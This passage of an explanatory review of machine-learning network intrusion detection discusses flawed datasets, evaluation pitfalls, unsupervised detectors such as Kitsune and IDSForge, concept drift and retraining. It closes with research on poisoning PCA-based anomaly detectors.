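Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows, relabelled the empty connections as attempted attacks, and trained the same type of classifier on the original and corrected data. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks found, and a perfect score is 1.

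| Attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Malicious scripts on a website | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the corrections, so it did not reveal the problem. On the original data, the classifier had learned to recognise botnet traffic partly by a packet that marks a refused connection. The higher scores on the corrected data show that the labels are more consistent, but the attacks are still simulated, and the result for malicious scripts is based on a handful of test examples.

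*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* identifies further flaws in the labels and in how the traffic was recorded. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the audit to the dataset's 2018 successor, where Engelen and colleagues had already noticed faulty flows.

Bad data are only one way to get a misleading result. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list ten:

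| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice, such as data from the future |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns an irrelevant clue |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data |
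| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with simpler methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The score hides errors that matter in use |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers overlook how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself |

Arp and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping in 73%. The papers were not a random sample, but the reviewers gave them the benefit of the doubt when the text was unclear. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls.

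Arp and colleagues ran experiments to see how much the pitfalls change results. In one, they trained Drebin, an Android malware detector, on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores, a mixture researchers can easily create by accident. It caught 96% of the malware, but only 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. The web address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app in the mixed data, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so that figure alone would again have hidden most of the drop in detection.

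Recent studies still have some of these limitations. In 2026, for instance, experiments by Uetz and colleagues and those in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* relied largely on simulated or planted activity. Simulation is sometimes the only option, and Arp and colleagues don't count a pitfall against researchers who limit their claims accordingly. Two examples are too few to show whether the field has improved since Arp and colleagues' review.

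### Whether to do without labels

These problems are one reason to train without labels, and the effort of labelling is another. Somebody who understands attacks has to examine the records, and Engelen and colleagues note that researchers often simulate attacks to avoid annotating real traffic. But some labels take almost no extra effort, as when people delete spam or analysts close alerts in the course of their work. Testing a system trained without labels also requires some labelled data, so leaving labels out of training saves only part of the effort.

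Labels also arrive late. Schultz and colleagues wrote in 2001 that eight to ten malicious programs appeared every day, and that scanners couldn't accurately detect most of them until someone had produced a signature. Arp and colleagues sometimes recommend waiting even longer, until the labels stop changing. The delay matters less when new attacks resemble earlier ones. Kolter and Maloof's detector had no labels for the 291 later programs and still caught nearly all of them.

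People and tools often disagree about the right label. Arp and colleagues note that researchers commonly take labels from VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus scanners, even though the results aren't always consistent. Part of the inconsistency arises because it isn't clear what deserves an alert, such as an empty connection from an attacker's machine. Without labels, an analyst still has to decide this, but only after the alert arrives.

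The best reason to do without labels is still that nobody can label an attack nobody has seen. An anomaly detector may detect such an attack if it looks unusual in whatever the detector measures. An intruder who uses a stolen password during office hours to read the files the employee normally reads may not look unusual. Even if the detector raises an alarm, the semantic gap remains, because an operator must still work out whether the unusual activity is an attack.

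Labels are worth using for spam and much malware, where they are plentiful and new examples resemble old ones. The case for learning without labels is stronger inside a company's network, where confirmed attacks are few and intruders vary their methods.

But training without labels doesn't protect researchers from bad test data. Arp and colleagues examined Kitsune, a detector that uses neural networks to learn normal traffic without labelled attacks. One of its tests used traffic recorded during a simulated infection by Mirai, a malicious program that takes over cameras and other connected devices. Kitsune takes 115 measurements for each packet. At a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless packets, it caught 88.2% of malicious ones.

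Arp and colleagues compared the neural network with a method that only counts packets in ten-second windows and flags any count far outside the usual range. The simpler method caught 99.6% at the same false-positive rate, because the attack had caused an enormous jump in traffic and all harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. Arp and colleagues did not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where an infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic. But since such a simple method can pass this test, passing it is no reason to prefer a neural network.

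## Learning normal behaviour without labels, from clustering to neural networks

Kitsune, which did worse than simple packet counting in Arp and colleagues' test, came fairly late in a line of work that goes back to about 2000. These anomaly detectors all turn each connection, login or log entry into a list of numbers, and they differ mainly in how they represent normal behaviour.

### Clustering

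A Columbia University undergraduate thesis, *Intrusion detection with unlabeled data using clustering* (2000), proposed finding intrusions in network records that nobody had classified. Eskin, Arnold and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in a patent, *Methods of unsupervised anomaly detection using a geometric framework*, whose earliest application dates from 2001.

The program first expresses every measurement as a number of standard deviations from its mean, so that a connection's size in bytes doesn't outweigh its duration in seconds. It then takes the connections one at a time and finds the nearest cluster to each. If that cluster is within a fixed distance, the connection joins it. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster. The program then treats the clusters with the most members as normal and everything in the others as anomalous.

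Suppose the fixed distance is 1 and the largest cluster is centred on the average connection. A connection that is 0.3 standard deviations above average in duration and 0.4 in size is 0.5 from the centre, so it joins that cluster. A connection that is 3 above average in duration and 4 in size is 5 from the centre, which is too far to join. If few other connections resemble it, it ends up in a small cluster and the program flags it.

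This only works if attacks are rare and look different from normal activity. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection* (2014) points out that a flood attack breaks the first assumption because it can produce about as many records as normal traffic. The program may then mistake the flood for a normal cluster. The KDD Cup training data consist mostly of attacks, so researchers have to use labels to remove most of the attacks before they can try clustering on the data.

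An early version of the Columbia method found 40–55% of attacks and flagged 1.3–2.3% of normal records. On a network with a million events a day, that would mean at least 13,000 false alarms daily. It is not clear that later clustering methods have solved this problem. *Bridging the Closed-World Gap* (2026) presents a clustering detector designed to be easy to interpret, with a false-positive rate of 15.3% on its test data. The paper proposes grading alerts so that analysts see the most extreme ones first. This helps analysts manage their workload but doesn't help them catch attacks that score low.

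### Compressing and rebuilding an observation

Another approach is to compress each observation, rebuild it from the compressed version and measure the error in the result. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older way to do this. *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026) credits Lakhina and colleagues with showing that PCA could help diagnose anomalies in the internet's backbone, the links that carry traffic between large networks.

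Say a company records how much data each computer sends and receives in an hour, again in standard deviations from the average. On most of its computers the two rise and fall together, so the records lie close to a diagonal line. PCA finds that line, which is the direction in which the records vary most. It keeps only each record's position along the line and rebuilds both numbers from it. Here that means replacing each number with the average of the two. If $x$ is the original record and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt one, the reconstruction error is

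$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Three computers might give these results:

| Activity | Sent, received | Rebuilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Video call | 2.0, 1.8 | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Large upload | 2.0, −1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Extremely heavy traffic both ways | 6.0, 6.0 | 6.0, 6.0 | 0 |

If the largest error during a month of ordinary activity was 0.5, the company might set its threshold there, and only the upload would raise an alert. Denning's method, with a limit of four standard deviations on each measurement, would have missed the upload because neither number is unusual by itself. But PCA misses the last computer, whose traffic is far outside the normal range but has no reconstruction error because it lies exactly on the line. A sensible detector would also check how far along the line each record falls.

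With hundreds of measurements, PCA keeps several directions instead of one, but it can only represent straight-line relationships. An autoencoder is a neural network that can also learn curved ones. Its output has as many numbers as its input, but a middle layer has fewer. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the output match the input as closely as possible. Since the narrow layer can't pass everything through, the network has to learn regularities in the data. After training on normal traffic, it should rebuild similar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, though it may rebuild some attacks well too.

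### Letting the data supply the task

An autoencoder needs no labels because the right answer for each record is the record itself. Self-supervised training uses the same trick more broadly, by having a model predict missing words or entries. A detector can then score new activity by how badly the model predicted it, for example with

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually appeared. If the model gave "Zurich" a probability of 0.5 and the log contains "Zurich", the score is 1. If the log contains a city to which the model gave one chance in 1,000, the score is about 10. ADALog and CAPTAIN both rely on this kind of prediction.

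High scores can also be meaningless. No model can predict a random session number, for example, so designers have to remove or discount such fields.

Network traffic can supply the training task too. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with ET-BERT, which first learns from unlabelled encrypted traffic. ET-BERT then trains on labelled examples to tell attacks from harmless traffic, so self-supervision here prepares the model for supervised learning.

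### Kitsune and its re-tests

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector meant to run on a cheap router and learn from the traffic passing through it. Most neural networks were too slow for this and needed an expert to label the data.

Kitsune describes each packet with 23 statistics, such as the rate and average size of recent packets from the same sender. It calculates them over five periods ranging from a tenth of a second to a minute, which gives the 115 measurements. It then groups measurements that tend to vary together and gives each group to a small autoencoder. A final autoencoder learns which combinations of the others' reconstruction errors are normal. Kitsune learns from each packet once and then discards it, so it needs little memory. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, 35 small autoencoders could handle about 5,400 packets a second, while a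 single large one could handle 1,000.

Kitsune stops changing when training ends. The simplest way to set its alert threshold is to multiply the largest error seen in training, $\phi$, by a sensitivity setting, $\beta$, of at least 1. Kitsune then raises an alert whenever a new packet's error reaches $\phi\beta$. A single packet with an unusually large error during training can therefore make the detector much less sensitive.

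Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks, eight on a network of surveillance cameras and one, the Mirai infection, on a network of household devices and PCs. For most of them, Kitsune trained on the first million packets, which took between 8 and 33 minutes to arrive. In one attack, an intruder inserted a Raspberry Pi into a cable to intercept the video. The intruder's packets didn't necessarily pass the point where Kitsune monitored traffic, but the interception changed the timing of the packets that did. Kitsune detected this better than a statistical method that could store all the training data and go through it repeatedly. Across the nine attacks, it did about as well as such methods, and better than two others that, like Kitsune, processed the data as they arrived.

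Many of the results are for a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless packets. The cameras each sent between 195 and 350 packets a second, so each would cause a false alert every three to five seconds unless something grouped the flagged packets together.

Later tests gave much less consistent results. Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, ran Kitsune on five datasets with its standard settings:

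| Dataset | Attacks found | Alerts that were correct | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stratosphere | 90% | 99.8% | 0.95 |
| Mirai | 88% | 99.99% | 0.94 |
| BoT-IoT | 86% | 82% | 0.84 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 21% | 2% | 0.04 |
| CICIDS2017 | 98% | 1% | 0.02 |

Kitsune did well on three datasets of traffic from cameras and other connected devices, but very badly on two from more varied networks. Judging by the figures for CICIDS2017, it flagged about 45% of the harmless traffic.

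Some of this may be due to the test. When a dataset was too large, Hesford and colleagues used a random sample of its traffic, which changes the packet rates and delays that Kitsune measures. CICIDS2017 also has the faults that Engelen and colleagues found.

The comparison with other detectors is less reliable still. A supervised neural network had the highest average F1, 0.85, but it seems to have flagged everything. It found 100% of the attacks in every dataset, and its accuracy always equalled the share of its alerts that were correct, which is only possible if it also flagged every harmless record. It scored well because nearly all the records in most of its tests were attacks. For CICIDS2017, its figures imply that 98% of the records were attacks, while Kitsune's imply about 0.5%, so the two detectors were evidently tested on different mixes of records. The results are decent evidence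 that Kitsune's performance depends heavily on the network, but almost no evidence about which detector is best.

### Rules that people can read

An analyst can't tell from a reconstruction error what was wrong with a connection. Some tools try to explain a finished detector by fitting simple rules to its decisions, but the rules may not match what the detector does. In tests by Fu and colleagues, even the closest approximation differed from its detector on 5–7% of connections.

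Their own system, IDSForge, learns the rules directly. It trains an autoencoder on harmless connections to each server, but the network produces a range for each measurement instead of a compressed copy. Fu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted web connection with an average packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets going to the server. IDSForge might turn this into the following rule:

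$$430 \le \text{average length} \le 610 \quad\text{and}\quad 9 \le \text{packets to server} \le 22$$

The rule describes a box around the original connection. During training, the network picks random points inside the box and rebuilds the connection from each of them. Other parts of the training objective reward small boxes that contain many harmless connections and penalise boxes so narrow that they would fit only one. Any connection that falls outside every box for its server raises an alert, and the explanation lists the conditions it broke in the nearest box. An operator can change or delete a rule without retraining.

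Fu and colleagues compared IDSForge with seven other detectors trained only on harmless traffic, using six public datasets. The table gives F1 scores as percentages:

| Dataset | IDSForge | Best of the seven | Kitsune |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.7 | 94.1 | 55.0 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 82.4 |
| CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 99.0 | 94.2 | 76.1 |
| TON-IoT | 99.5 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| Kitsune's own data | 99.2 | 92.2 | 84.7 |
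| CICIoT2023 | 98.8 | 92.9 | 78.4 |

IDSForge also did about as well as two supervised detectors. Fu and colleagues loaded its rules into Suricata, a widely used program that matches traffic against rules. With these rules, Suricata handled 7.8 gigabits a second and still scored above 97.5%.

These results are very good, but half the connections in the test sets were attacks. On CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge flagged 0.34% of harmless connections. At that rate, the earlier example of a million events a day with ten attacks would produce about 3,400 false alarms a day, and only 0.3% of alerts would be for real attacks. Kitsune's 55% is lower than the 67% a program would score on these balanced test sets by flagging every connection.

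Each rule is readable on its own, but there are 15,850 of them for CIC-IDS2017 alone. They also don't close the semantic gap, because an analyst can see that packets were longer than usual but still has to find out why.

False-positive rates can be far higher for other kinds of detector and in other settings. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) evaluated provenance-based detectors for industrial use. These analyse records of which program started which process or opened which file. One of them, Nodlink, produced 39,830 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 18.5%. In a further experiment, filtering Nodlink's output with an unsupervised method that groups related processes cut the rate from about 25% to about 10%.

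More complex models don't reliably do better on this kind of data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites work by Bilot and colleagues in which a lightweight detector, Velox, matched or beat more complex ones on many DARPA datasets. It is unclear how much such results are due to the detectors and how much to easy tests. Arp and colleagues raised much the same doubt about Kitsune.

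### Where labels come back

Kitsune and IDSForge, like CAPTAIN, train without examples of attacks but need training data that somebody has checked or can safely assume to be harmless. Eskin and colleagues call this supervised anomaly detection, and keep "unsupervised" for methods that can start from a mixture of normal activity and attacks. Most later researchers use "unsupervised" for both. The difference matters because a detector trained on data assumed to be clean may learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder is already on the network during training. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest running a signature-based detector alongside Kitsune.

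Researchers can easily get clean data because they decide when the attacks start or can look up which records are attacks. Fu and colleagues used the datasets' labels to select harmless connections for training. A company has no such labels, and it may need clean data more than once. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) note in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* that retraining an unsupervised detector requires a new supply.

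Before settling on boxes, Fu and colleagues compared six types of model on labelled data from CIC-IDS2017. An ordinary decision tree did best, with an F1 score of 99.4% using the same eight measurements as IDSForge. This was a reasonable way to choose, but it means that knowledge of the attacks helped shape a detector that never trained on them. The tree's high score also suggests that the attacks in this dataset are fairly easy to separate from normal traffic.

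Setting the threshold is harder without labels. Xu et al. (2026), in *GESR*, argue that researchers should measure how many attacks a detector finds at a fixed, low false-positive rate, because analysts can only examine a limited number of alerts. Mirsky and colleagues did this for Kitsune, but they needed labels to find the threshold that flagged exactly 0.1% of harmless packets. Without labels, a company can instead pick the threshold that produces as many alerts as its analysts can handle, but it won't know how many attacks the detector misses.

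### Unknown attacks and harmless changes

Detectors trained only on normal activity can find attacks that nobody has seen before, at least in experiments. The best evidence from IDSForge comes from CIC-IDS2017, a five-day dataset with no attacks on the first day, Monday. After training on Monday alone, IDSForge scored 97.6% on a test that included attacks from the whole week. Of the two supervised detectors, which had also trained on Tuesday's attacks, ET-BERT scored 63.3% and the other scored 78.6%. They caught up only after training on the full week. This supports training without attack labels, although the attacks are simulated and the dataset is easy.

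An attacker who behaves like an ordinary user is much harder to detect. In the PCA example, suppose a thief copies files slowly, so that the computer sends 0.3 standard deviations more than average and receives 0.1 more. The reconstruction error is 0.02, the same as for the video call, so no threshold can separate the two. IDSForge has the same limitation. If the thief logs in with a stolen password and opens a connection with 12 packets to the server and an average packet length of 500 bytes, the connection falls inside the box whatever it contains. Fu and colleagues leave to future work both attackers who imitate normal traffic and attacks hidden inside normal-looking connections.

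Now suppose the company updates its website, and the new pages raise the average packet length to 700 bytes. Unless another box covers the new connections, the detector that missed the thief raises a false alert for every visitor to those pages.

Real networks change in this way all the time. Mousavipour and colleagues list system updates and security patches among the causes of both false alarms and missed attacks. Detectors built for unchanging data mistake new normal activity for anomalies, as Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*.

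*Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) describes engineers' experience with an unsupervised detector on a working mobile network. They found it useful, and it gave early warning of some problems. But planned changes produced persistent anomalies, and the engineers had to decide which mattered and which were the new normal. The detector covered faults in general, not just attacks, so its successes don't show that it would catch an intruder. Planned changes should cause much the same difficulty in security.

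These detectors flag unusual measurements, so their success depends little on whether an attack is new. They can miss an old attack that doesn't change the measurements and catch a new one that floods the network.

### "Self-learning" products

Security companies often advertise detection that learns by itself. The British company Darktrace, for example, sells "self-learning AI" that models what is normal for each customer instead of relying on examples of past attacks. This fairly describes a real technique, which appeals to companies that have no labelled attacks. But readers can easily infer more than the description supports, such as that the product needs no setup or will recognise any new attack.

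Outside researchers have mostly tested systems whose code is public, so the independent evidence on commercial products is indirect. It gives little support to the stronger reading. Mirsky and colleagues described Kitsune as "plug and play", but its F1 score in Hesford and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.02 to 0.95. Hesford and colleagues also tested Slips, a free program that its developers maintain for practical use. The developers say it uses machine learning to detect malicious behaviour. Its F1 score averaged 0.13, and it found none of the attacks in two of the five datasets. Hesford and colleagues concluded that detectors of this kind may need tuning to each network.

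Hesford and colleagues considered 15 systems but could use only four. Most of the others failed because of errors or missing code. A commercial product should install properly, and its maker may tune it for each customer, so it could well perform better than these research systems. It would still need clean training data and could still miss an intruder whose behaviour looks normal.

A buyer can get more direct evidence by running a product on its own network for a few months, allowing it only to send alerts. The trial should include a major software update. The buyer can also hire testers to stage attacks without warning the vendor, including some that use stolen passwords during office hours. The buyer would then know how many false alarms the product causes on that network and how many of the staged attacks it misses.

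## Detectors that retrain themselves and attackers who corrupt the training

A detector that passes such a trial can still fail a year later, because the network it learned from keeps changing. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) measured this decay by replaying public recordings of network traffic in time order, in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*. They trained a classifier on Wednesday's traffic from one recording, CICIDS2017, and left it unchanged. On Friday's traffic, which included new kinds of attack, its balanced accuracy was 51.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of harmless traffic it lets through, so guessing scores 50%. When software retrained the classifier along the way, the score rose to about 87%.

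CICIDS2017 exaggerates the speed of decay, because its makers staged different attacks on different days. On another dataset, UNSW-NB15, the unchanged classifier still scored 83–84%, and retraining added about eight points. The retraining also used correct labels, which a company would have to obtain.

### Two kinds of drift

Researchers call this problem concept drift. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, define it as a change in the joint probability of $x$, the measurements of an event, and $y$, its label:

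$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Either factor on the right can change. $P(x)$ describes how common each kind of activity is. It changed when many people began working from home in 2020, although logins from home were as harmless as earlier logins from the office.

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that activity with measurements $x$ is an attack. Suppose a company's support staff use a remote-control program until June, when the company removes it and switches to another product. A connection from the old program was almost certainly harmless in May, but one with the same measurements in July probably belongs to an intruder. Zha and colleagues give the example of a new attack that makes the old boundary between harmless and malicious traffic invalid.

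A system that updates itself without labels can detect a change in $P(x)$ by comparing this month's traffic with last month's. It can't measure a change in $P(y \mid x)$ in the same way, because the unlabelled records don't include $y$.

### One update, step by step

An update usually begins with a drift monitor, a program that compares recent traffic with a reference sample. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the samples on a single measurement, such as packet length. For every possible value, it compares the share of records below that value in each sample, and it reports the largest gap. If 60% of the reference packets are shorter than 500 bytes but only 35% of the recent ones are, the largest gap is at least 0.25. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues set their alarm at a level that 5% of windows exceeded in a calm period, and waited for three alarms in a row. If windows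 were independent, three given calm windows would all exceed that level about once in 8,000 times.

The system then selects data to learn from, typically the most recent traffic plus some older examples. People label these records, or the system assigns provisional labels itself. It trains a new model on them while the old one keeps running. Ideally, it then tests both models on a few records whose labels people have confirmed, and replaces the old model only if the new one does at least as well. After a replacement, the monitor takes a new reference sample and measures future drift against it.

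A drift alarm is a poor guide to whether updating the model will help. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined 250 alarms from their monitor and found practically no correlation between the size of the drift and how much better the new model performed. The old model's recent accuracy was far more informative, with a correlation of about −0.7, meaning that updates tended to help more when the old model had been doing worse. But unlike drift, accuracy can't be measured without labels.

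### Forgetting

A neural network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the same weights that held the old knowledge, and it doesn't correct the errors this causes on old data.

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a supervised classifier in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. They split eight classes of CICIDS2017 traffic (seven attacks and harmless traffic) into four rounds of two classes each. A network trained on each round in turn, using only that round's data, ended with 0.5% accuracy across all eight classes because it labelled nearly everything as one of the last two attacks.

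That test is harsher than real life, since harmless traffic appeared only in the first round. When Ariffin and colleagues included it in every round, accuracy rose to 77%. But harmless traffic made up 77% of the test records, so a program that labeled everything harmless would have been about as accurate.

The usual remedy for forgetting is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the system mixes into each new round of training. With 1% of each class's training records in the buffer, accuracy was 99.5% in the harsher test and 99.8% in the more realistic one. A network trained on all the data at once scored 99.97% and 99.6%. Forgetting seems fairly easy to prevent in this dataset, at least when all the labels are correct.

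Zha and colleagues point out, though, that old traffic can contain sensitive information about users and that storing it is often impractical. Their system, DriftXpert, keeps no buffer of old traffic. It freezes some of the neural network's weights during an update and keeps the network's internal representation of new traffic aligned with the old model's.

### Learning from provisional labels

In *ACORN-IDS*, Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026) tried to get the benefits of continual learning without labelled attacks. For each round, their detector needs a small set of traffic known to be harmless and a larger unlabelled stream that may contain attacks.

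ACORN-IDS sorts the stream into clusters and finds the nearest cluster to each trusted record. Any cluster that attracts at least one trusted record gets the provisional label "normal", and all the others get "anomalous". An autoencoder then learns to compress the records in a way that keeps the two groups apart. For each record it compares the distance to another with the same provisional label, $d_s$, and the distance to one with the opposite label, $d_o$. The penalty is

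$$\max(d_s - d_o + 0.2,\; 0)$$

If a normal record is 0.5 from another normal one and 0.6 from an anomalous one, the penalty is 0.1. It falls to zero once the anomalous record is at least 0.2 farther away than the normal one. A second penalty, for failing to rebuild the original record, makes the autoencoder less likely to discard information that might help detect later attacks.

As its last step, ACORN-IDS fits PCA to the compressed versions of the trusted records alone and flags new records that PCA reconstructs poorly. To limit forgetting, it keeps two memories of up to 10,000 records each, one of trusted traffic and one of the unlabelled stream with its provisional labels. Each is a random sample in which old and recent records are equally likely to be kept. Two more complex ways of choosing which records to keep did worse overall.

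Provisional labels can make mistakes permanent. If the company launches a video service before the trusted set includes any video traffic, the new traffic forms its own cluster and gets the label "anomalous", and the autoencoder learns to push it away from normal traffic. The label then goes into memory and influences later rounds. A single trusted record can also get a whole cluster labeled normal, including any attacks in it. Fuhrman and colleagues limit the damage by fitting the final PCA only to trusted traffic. But discarding the old labels isn't a solution, because performance fell sharply when they recalculated those labels each round instead of storing them.

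Systems without such an anchor can drift further. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite work by Kan and colleagues on a malware detector that got worse as it updated itself using its own unverified labels.

Fuhrman and colleagues tested ACORN-IDS on five public datasets, each split into four or five rounds with different attacks. In the harder version of the test, normal traffic also changed between rounds. The detector's final F1 score was on average about 18% higher than the best rival's in the harder test, and about 44% higher in the easier one, where only the attacks changed. Its performance on earlier rounds fell by an average of 0.7 points in the harder test and 1.9 in the easier one. The formula printed for this average would understate the loss by a factor of two or more, but the loss would still be small after correcting for that.

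These scores are for attacks that had already appeared in the unlabelled stream. On attacks from future rounds, ACORN-IDS averaged 0.57 in the harder test, compared with 0.59 for the rival SLAD and 0.56 for ordinary PCA, after the researchers gave both the same memory of trusted traffic. On CICIDS2017 it scored only 0.29. Learning from the stream evidently helps detect attacks that are in it, but there is little sign that it helps detect attacks that have not yet appeared.

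ACORN-IDS sets its alert threshold two standard deviations above the average error on trusted records. If the errors follow a bell curve, this threshold flags about 2.3% of harmless traffic, or 23,000 false alarms per million harmless events. Most networks would need a stricter threshold, and the F1 scores don't show how many attacks the method would catch at that threshold.

### Checking a new model before it replaces the old one

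A retrained model isn't necessarily better than the one it replaces. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied a simple safeguard that tests both models on 32 freshly labelled records, half of them attacks, and keeps the old model unless the new one does at least as well. A stricter version also keeps the old model when the two tie.

The check looked very valuable in an early experiment on the ToN-IoT dataset. Compared with never updating, accepting every new model reduced balanced accuracy by 1.64 points, while updating with the check raised it by 0.79 points.

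Further experiments showed that much of this harm came from how the researchers had built the new models. Each one had to use measurements scaled to suit the old model's training data, and it trained on 512 records per class while the old model had trained on 2,000. Once each new model scaled its own data, updating was beneficial on average in all three datasets that had drifted. The smaller training sets still did some harm when nothing had drifted and an update was pointless. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with keeping the old model:

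| Dataset, without drift | 512 per class, always replace | 512 per class, strict check | 2,000 per class, always replace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CICIDS2017 | −1.70 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

With equal amounts of training data, the harm practically disappeared, leaving nothing for the check to fix. The same was true under gradual drift, where always replacing the model raised balanced accuracy by 7.1, 3.9 and 1.1 points on the three datasets. These are averages, so the check might still stop an occasional very bad model. But a company that can get more training data may benefit more from doing so than from improving the check.

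Too much caution can also forgo most of the benefit of retraining. In the replay from Wednesday to Friday, always replacing the model gained 35 points and the simple check gained 28. The most cautious rule, which required strong statistical evidence that the new model was better, gained less than one point because it almost never accepted an update. On UNSW-NB15, where the old model was still fairly good, the simple check gained as much as always replacing the model or slightly more in both replays. The cautious rule did the same in one replay and gained slightly less in the other. Always replacing the model did at least as well overall as never updating it in all 13 time-ordered replays.

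The classifier in these experiments was weak, with false-positive rates of roughly 27–31% on two datasets under drift, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to better detectors. Even the 32 labels are hard to obtain. On a network with ten attacks in a million events, someone would have to inspect about 1.6 million random records to find 16 attacks. In a simulation by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, searching among alerts reduced the work by a factor of five to eight. That still leaves at least 200,000 records, so staging attacks for the test may be more practical.

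Fernández-Barrios and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the training data, the drift alarms or the test records. Fuhrman and colleagues didn't test ACORN-IDS against tampering either.

### Attackers as teachers

Anyone who can send traffic over a network has some influence over a detector that learns from that traffic, as Axelsson warned in 2000. Researchers call it poisoning when an attacker uses this influence to corrupt the model. In 2006, several members of a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a paper titled "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" The group then tried poisoning on a detector that networking researchers took seriously.

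Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked the PCA method that Lakhina and colleagues had developed for backbone networks. They used traffic from Abilene, a network connecting 12 sites. The detector learned normal traffic from one week and looked for anomalies in the next. The attacker controlled one site and wanted to launch a flood from it without setting off an alarm, so during the training week the attacker sent extra junk traffic along the route the flood would take.

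The junk works because PCA follows the directions in which traffic varies most. In the earlier example of computers that send and receive data, that direction was a diagonal line, and the error was 4.5 for the large upload and 0.02 for the video call. Suppose an intruder sends junk in irregular bursts for a week, so that the amount sent varies far more than the amount received. If the company retrains in the same units, the line tilts towards the axis for data sent. In the extreme case, leaving aside any change in the averages, PCA keeps only the amount sent and rebuilds the amount received as average. The error is then the square of the difference between the amount received and its average, which is 1 for the upload and 3.24 for the video call. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging video calls now misses the upload.

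On clean data, the Abilene detector missed 4% of the flood attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The attacker in these tests sent more junk when the site's own link was already busy, which was more effective than sending it without regard to other traffic.

### Slow poisoning

A sudden 10% increase might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tried spreading the poison over several weeks. They named this the Boiling Frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper by the same group, notes that the attacker needs far less junk traffic this way but has to wait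 moderately longer.

A simpler detector shows why patience helps. Suppose it flags any server whose traffic grows by more than 20% over the previous week. An intruder who doubles the traffic at once sets off an alarm. Growth of 15% a week never does, because each week becomes the baseline for the next, and after five weeks the traffic has doubled anyway:

$$1.15^5 \approx 2.01$$

Keeping more directions in PCA did not stop the attacks, so Rubinstein and colleagues planned to try robust versions of PCA. Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme values. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the median is 3. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues evaluated three poisoning schemes against the PCA detector and developed a defence. Robust methods should generally work better against sudden poisoning than slow poisoning, since a patient attacker can avoid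 sending anything extreme.

### Poisoning detectors in industrial plants

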